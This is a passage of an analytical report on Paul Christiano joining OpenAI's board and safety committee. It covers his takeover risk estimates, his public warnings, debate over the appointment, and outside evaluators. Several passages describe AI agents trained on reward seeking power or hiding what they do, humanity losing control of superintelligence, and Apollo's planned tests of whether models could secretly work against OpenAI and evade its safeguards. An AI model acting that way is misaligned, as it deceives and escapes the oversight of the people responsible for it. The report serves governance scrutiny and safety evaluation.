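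Christiano argues that once AI systems can do all of AI research, better algorithms produce better automated researchers, which find better algorithms. He thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome limits on computing power. If so, six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the nine or so years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

He also worries about training. Developers reward AI agents for scoring well, which could lead the agents to seek power or hide what they do if that earns more reward, and he thinks recent incidents show the danger is real. If companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before they solve this problem, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but said these numbers expressed his beliefs and did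 not come from a model.

Christiano gave wide ranges, including several months to several years for full automation of AI research, and said he was encouraged by how seriously the other directors took the problem. Both points weigh against a possible criticism that he arrived with his mind made up. His statement makes very clear what he believed and how sure he was, which would help a selector looking for commitment to the mission, but it doesn't cover what he would do if the committee outvoted him.

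### The November warnings

Christiano remained outspoken in public after he joined OpenAI's board. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying, when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in early November, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He put the chance that AI would end people's normal lives within a year at "maybe 20 percent", including collateral damage. He also compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip, but only if developers built AI as fast as they could, a condition that Wilkins omits from the article's opening sentence.

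A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with him, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). In it he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", more than double his one-year estimate from September. He also thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down. He was a member of the committee responsible for noticing when things started to go wrong, and he doubted that governance was mature enough to do so.

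He also called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. He argued that if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival state that had stolen its methods could carry on. He said that fixing security would take at least some months and possibly six to 12 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He admitted that few people shared his view, and said he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

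Christiano said that OpenAI should stop a central part of its research at once, which went much further than the research paper over which Altman tried to remove Toner in 2023. Nobody is known to have tried to remove Christiano in the weeks that followed. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI knew his views when it appointed him, and that Toner's paper also praised a competitor. Even so, Christiano's case is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's board can tolerate open disagreement.

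However, Christiano may not have the power to get what he asked for on the podcast, which would require winning a vote. The agreements let the committee oversee safety in development and require safeguards "up to and including" a halt to releases, but they do not mention a halt to research on algorithms. Whitmer thinks the committee can arguably define its own remit. If so, Christiano could ask his colleagues to try to include that power. He did not say where any of them stood.

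### How people read the appointment

OpenAI's supporters can take the appointment as proof that the board wants dissent, since the company publicly praised a man who had said it was not on track, then put him on the committee that can stop its products. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) interprets the appointment as a political signal, and not a reassuring one, because it came as OpenAI faced new criticism of its safety procedures. Both readings could be right, since a company under criticism may appoint a real critic to look better.

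A rough calculation suggests that Christiano's committee seat matters a good deal more than his seat on the Foundation's board, which weakens the objection that one seat among many changes little. He has one vote of eleven on the board and, if nobody else has joined or left, one of five on the committee. Suppose a member proposes a halt, and every other member independently supports it 30% of the time. On the committee, the proposal passes 35% of the time, or 66% if one of the others is certain to support it. On the board, the same certain vote raises the chance only from 15% to 27%.

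This assumes that colleagues decide on the merits. If they come to treat Christiano's votes as automatic, they will learn nothing from his support, and they may discount the next proposal because he backs it. Loeber made a similar complaint about the safety-minded directors of 2023. Managers could also become guarded around a director who speaks so freely in public, as Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts. However, the agreements guarantee that the committee's chair receives information that managers cannot easily withhold.

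Wilkins argues that Christiano contradicts himself by serving at all. If researchers like Christiano really believe their company's products could wipe out humanity, he asks, why are they not "ripping the wires out of the walls"? Christiano answers most of this in his statement. He joined to oversee the work rather than do it. If he resigned, OpenAI would carry on, and his replacement might well be less worried about the risks.

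A better version of the complaint is that an alarmed expert who agrees to serve makes the company look more responsible, even if he writes that he doesn't endorse it. Benjamin Ross Hoffman said the same of Open Philanthropy's seat in 2017. Christiano asks outsiders to ignore his presence and look at verifiable results, but the committee publishes few results, so many people will judge by his presence anyway.

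Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people* compares Christiano with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic the day before Christiano's appointment. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that attracted more than 125 million views. He gave up any inside influence by leaving, while Christiano has a vote and access to information and can still resign later. But a director who keeps postponing resignation may never resign, so it would help to know in advance what would make him leave.

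### What has followed

OpenAI does not seem to have appointed another director by late November 2026. Its first public report on progress towards the mission was due around the end of October, a year after the restructuring. In early September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed models, which directors it counts as independent, and how directors on both boards handle their divided loyalties. Those answers would show outsiders how the legal duty works in practice.

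The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already had such a committee, so the auditor may matter more there.

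OpenAI cited the accord on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would catch them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

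Outside assessors could make up for some of what the directors lack. A bank chief who cannot judge a safety test can read Apollo's conclusion, and a part-time committee without its own staff gets a second source of information. But if the assessors find a serious problem, the directors will still have to decide whether to hold back a product that customers, including some of the directors' own companies, are waiting for.
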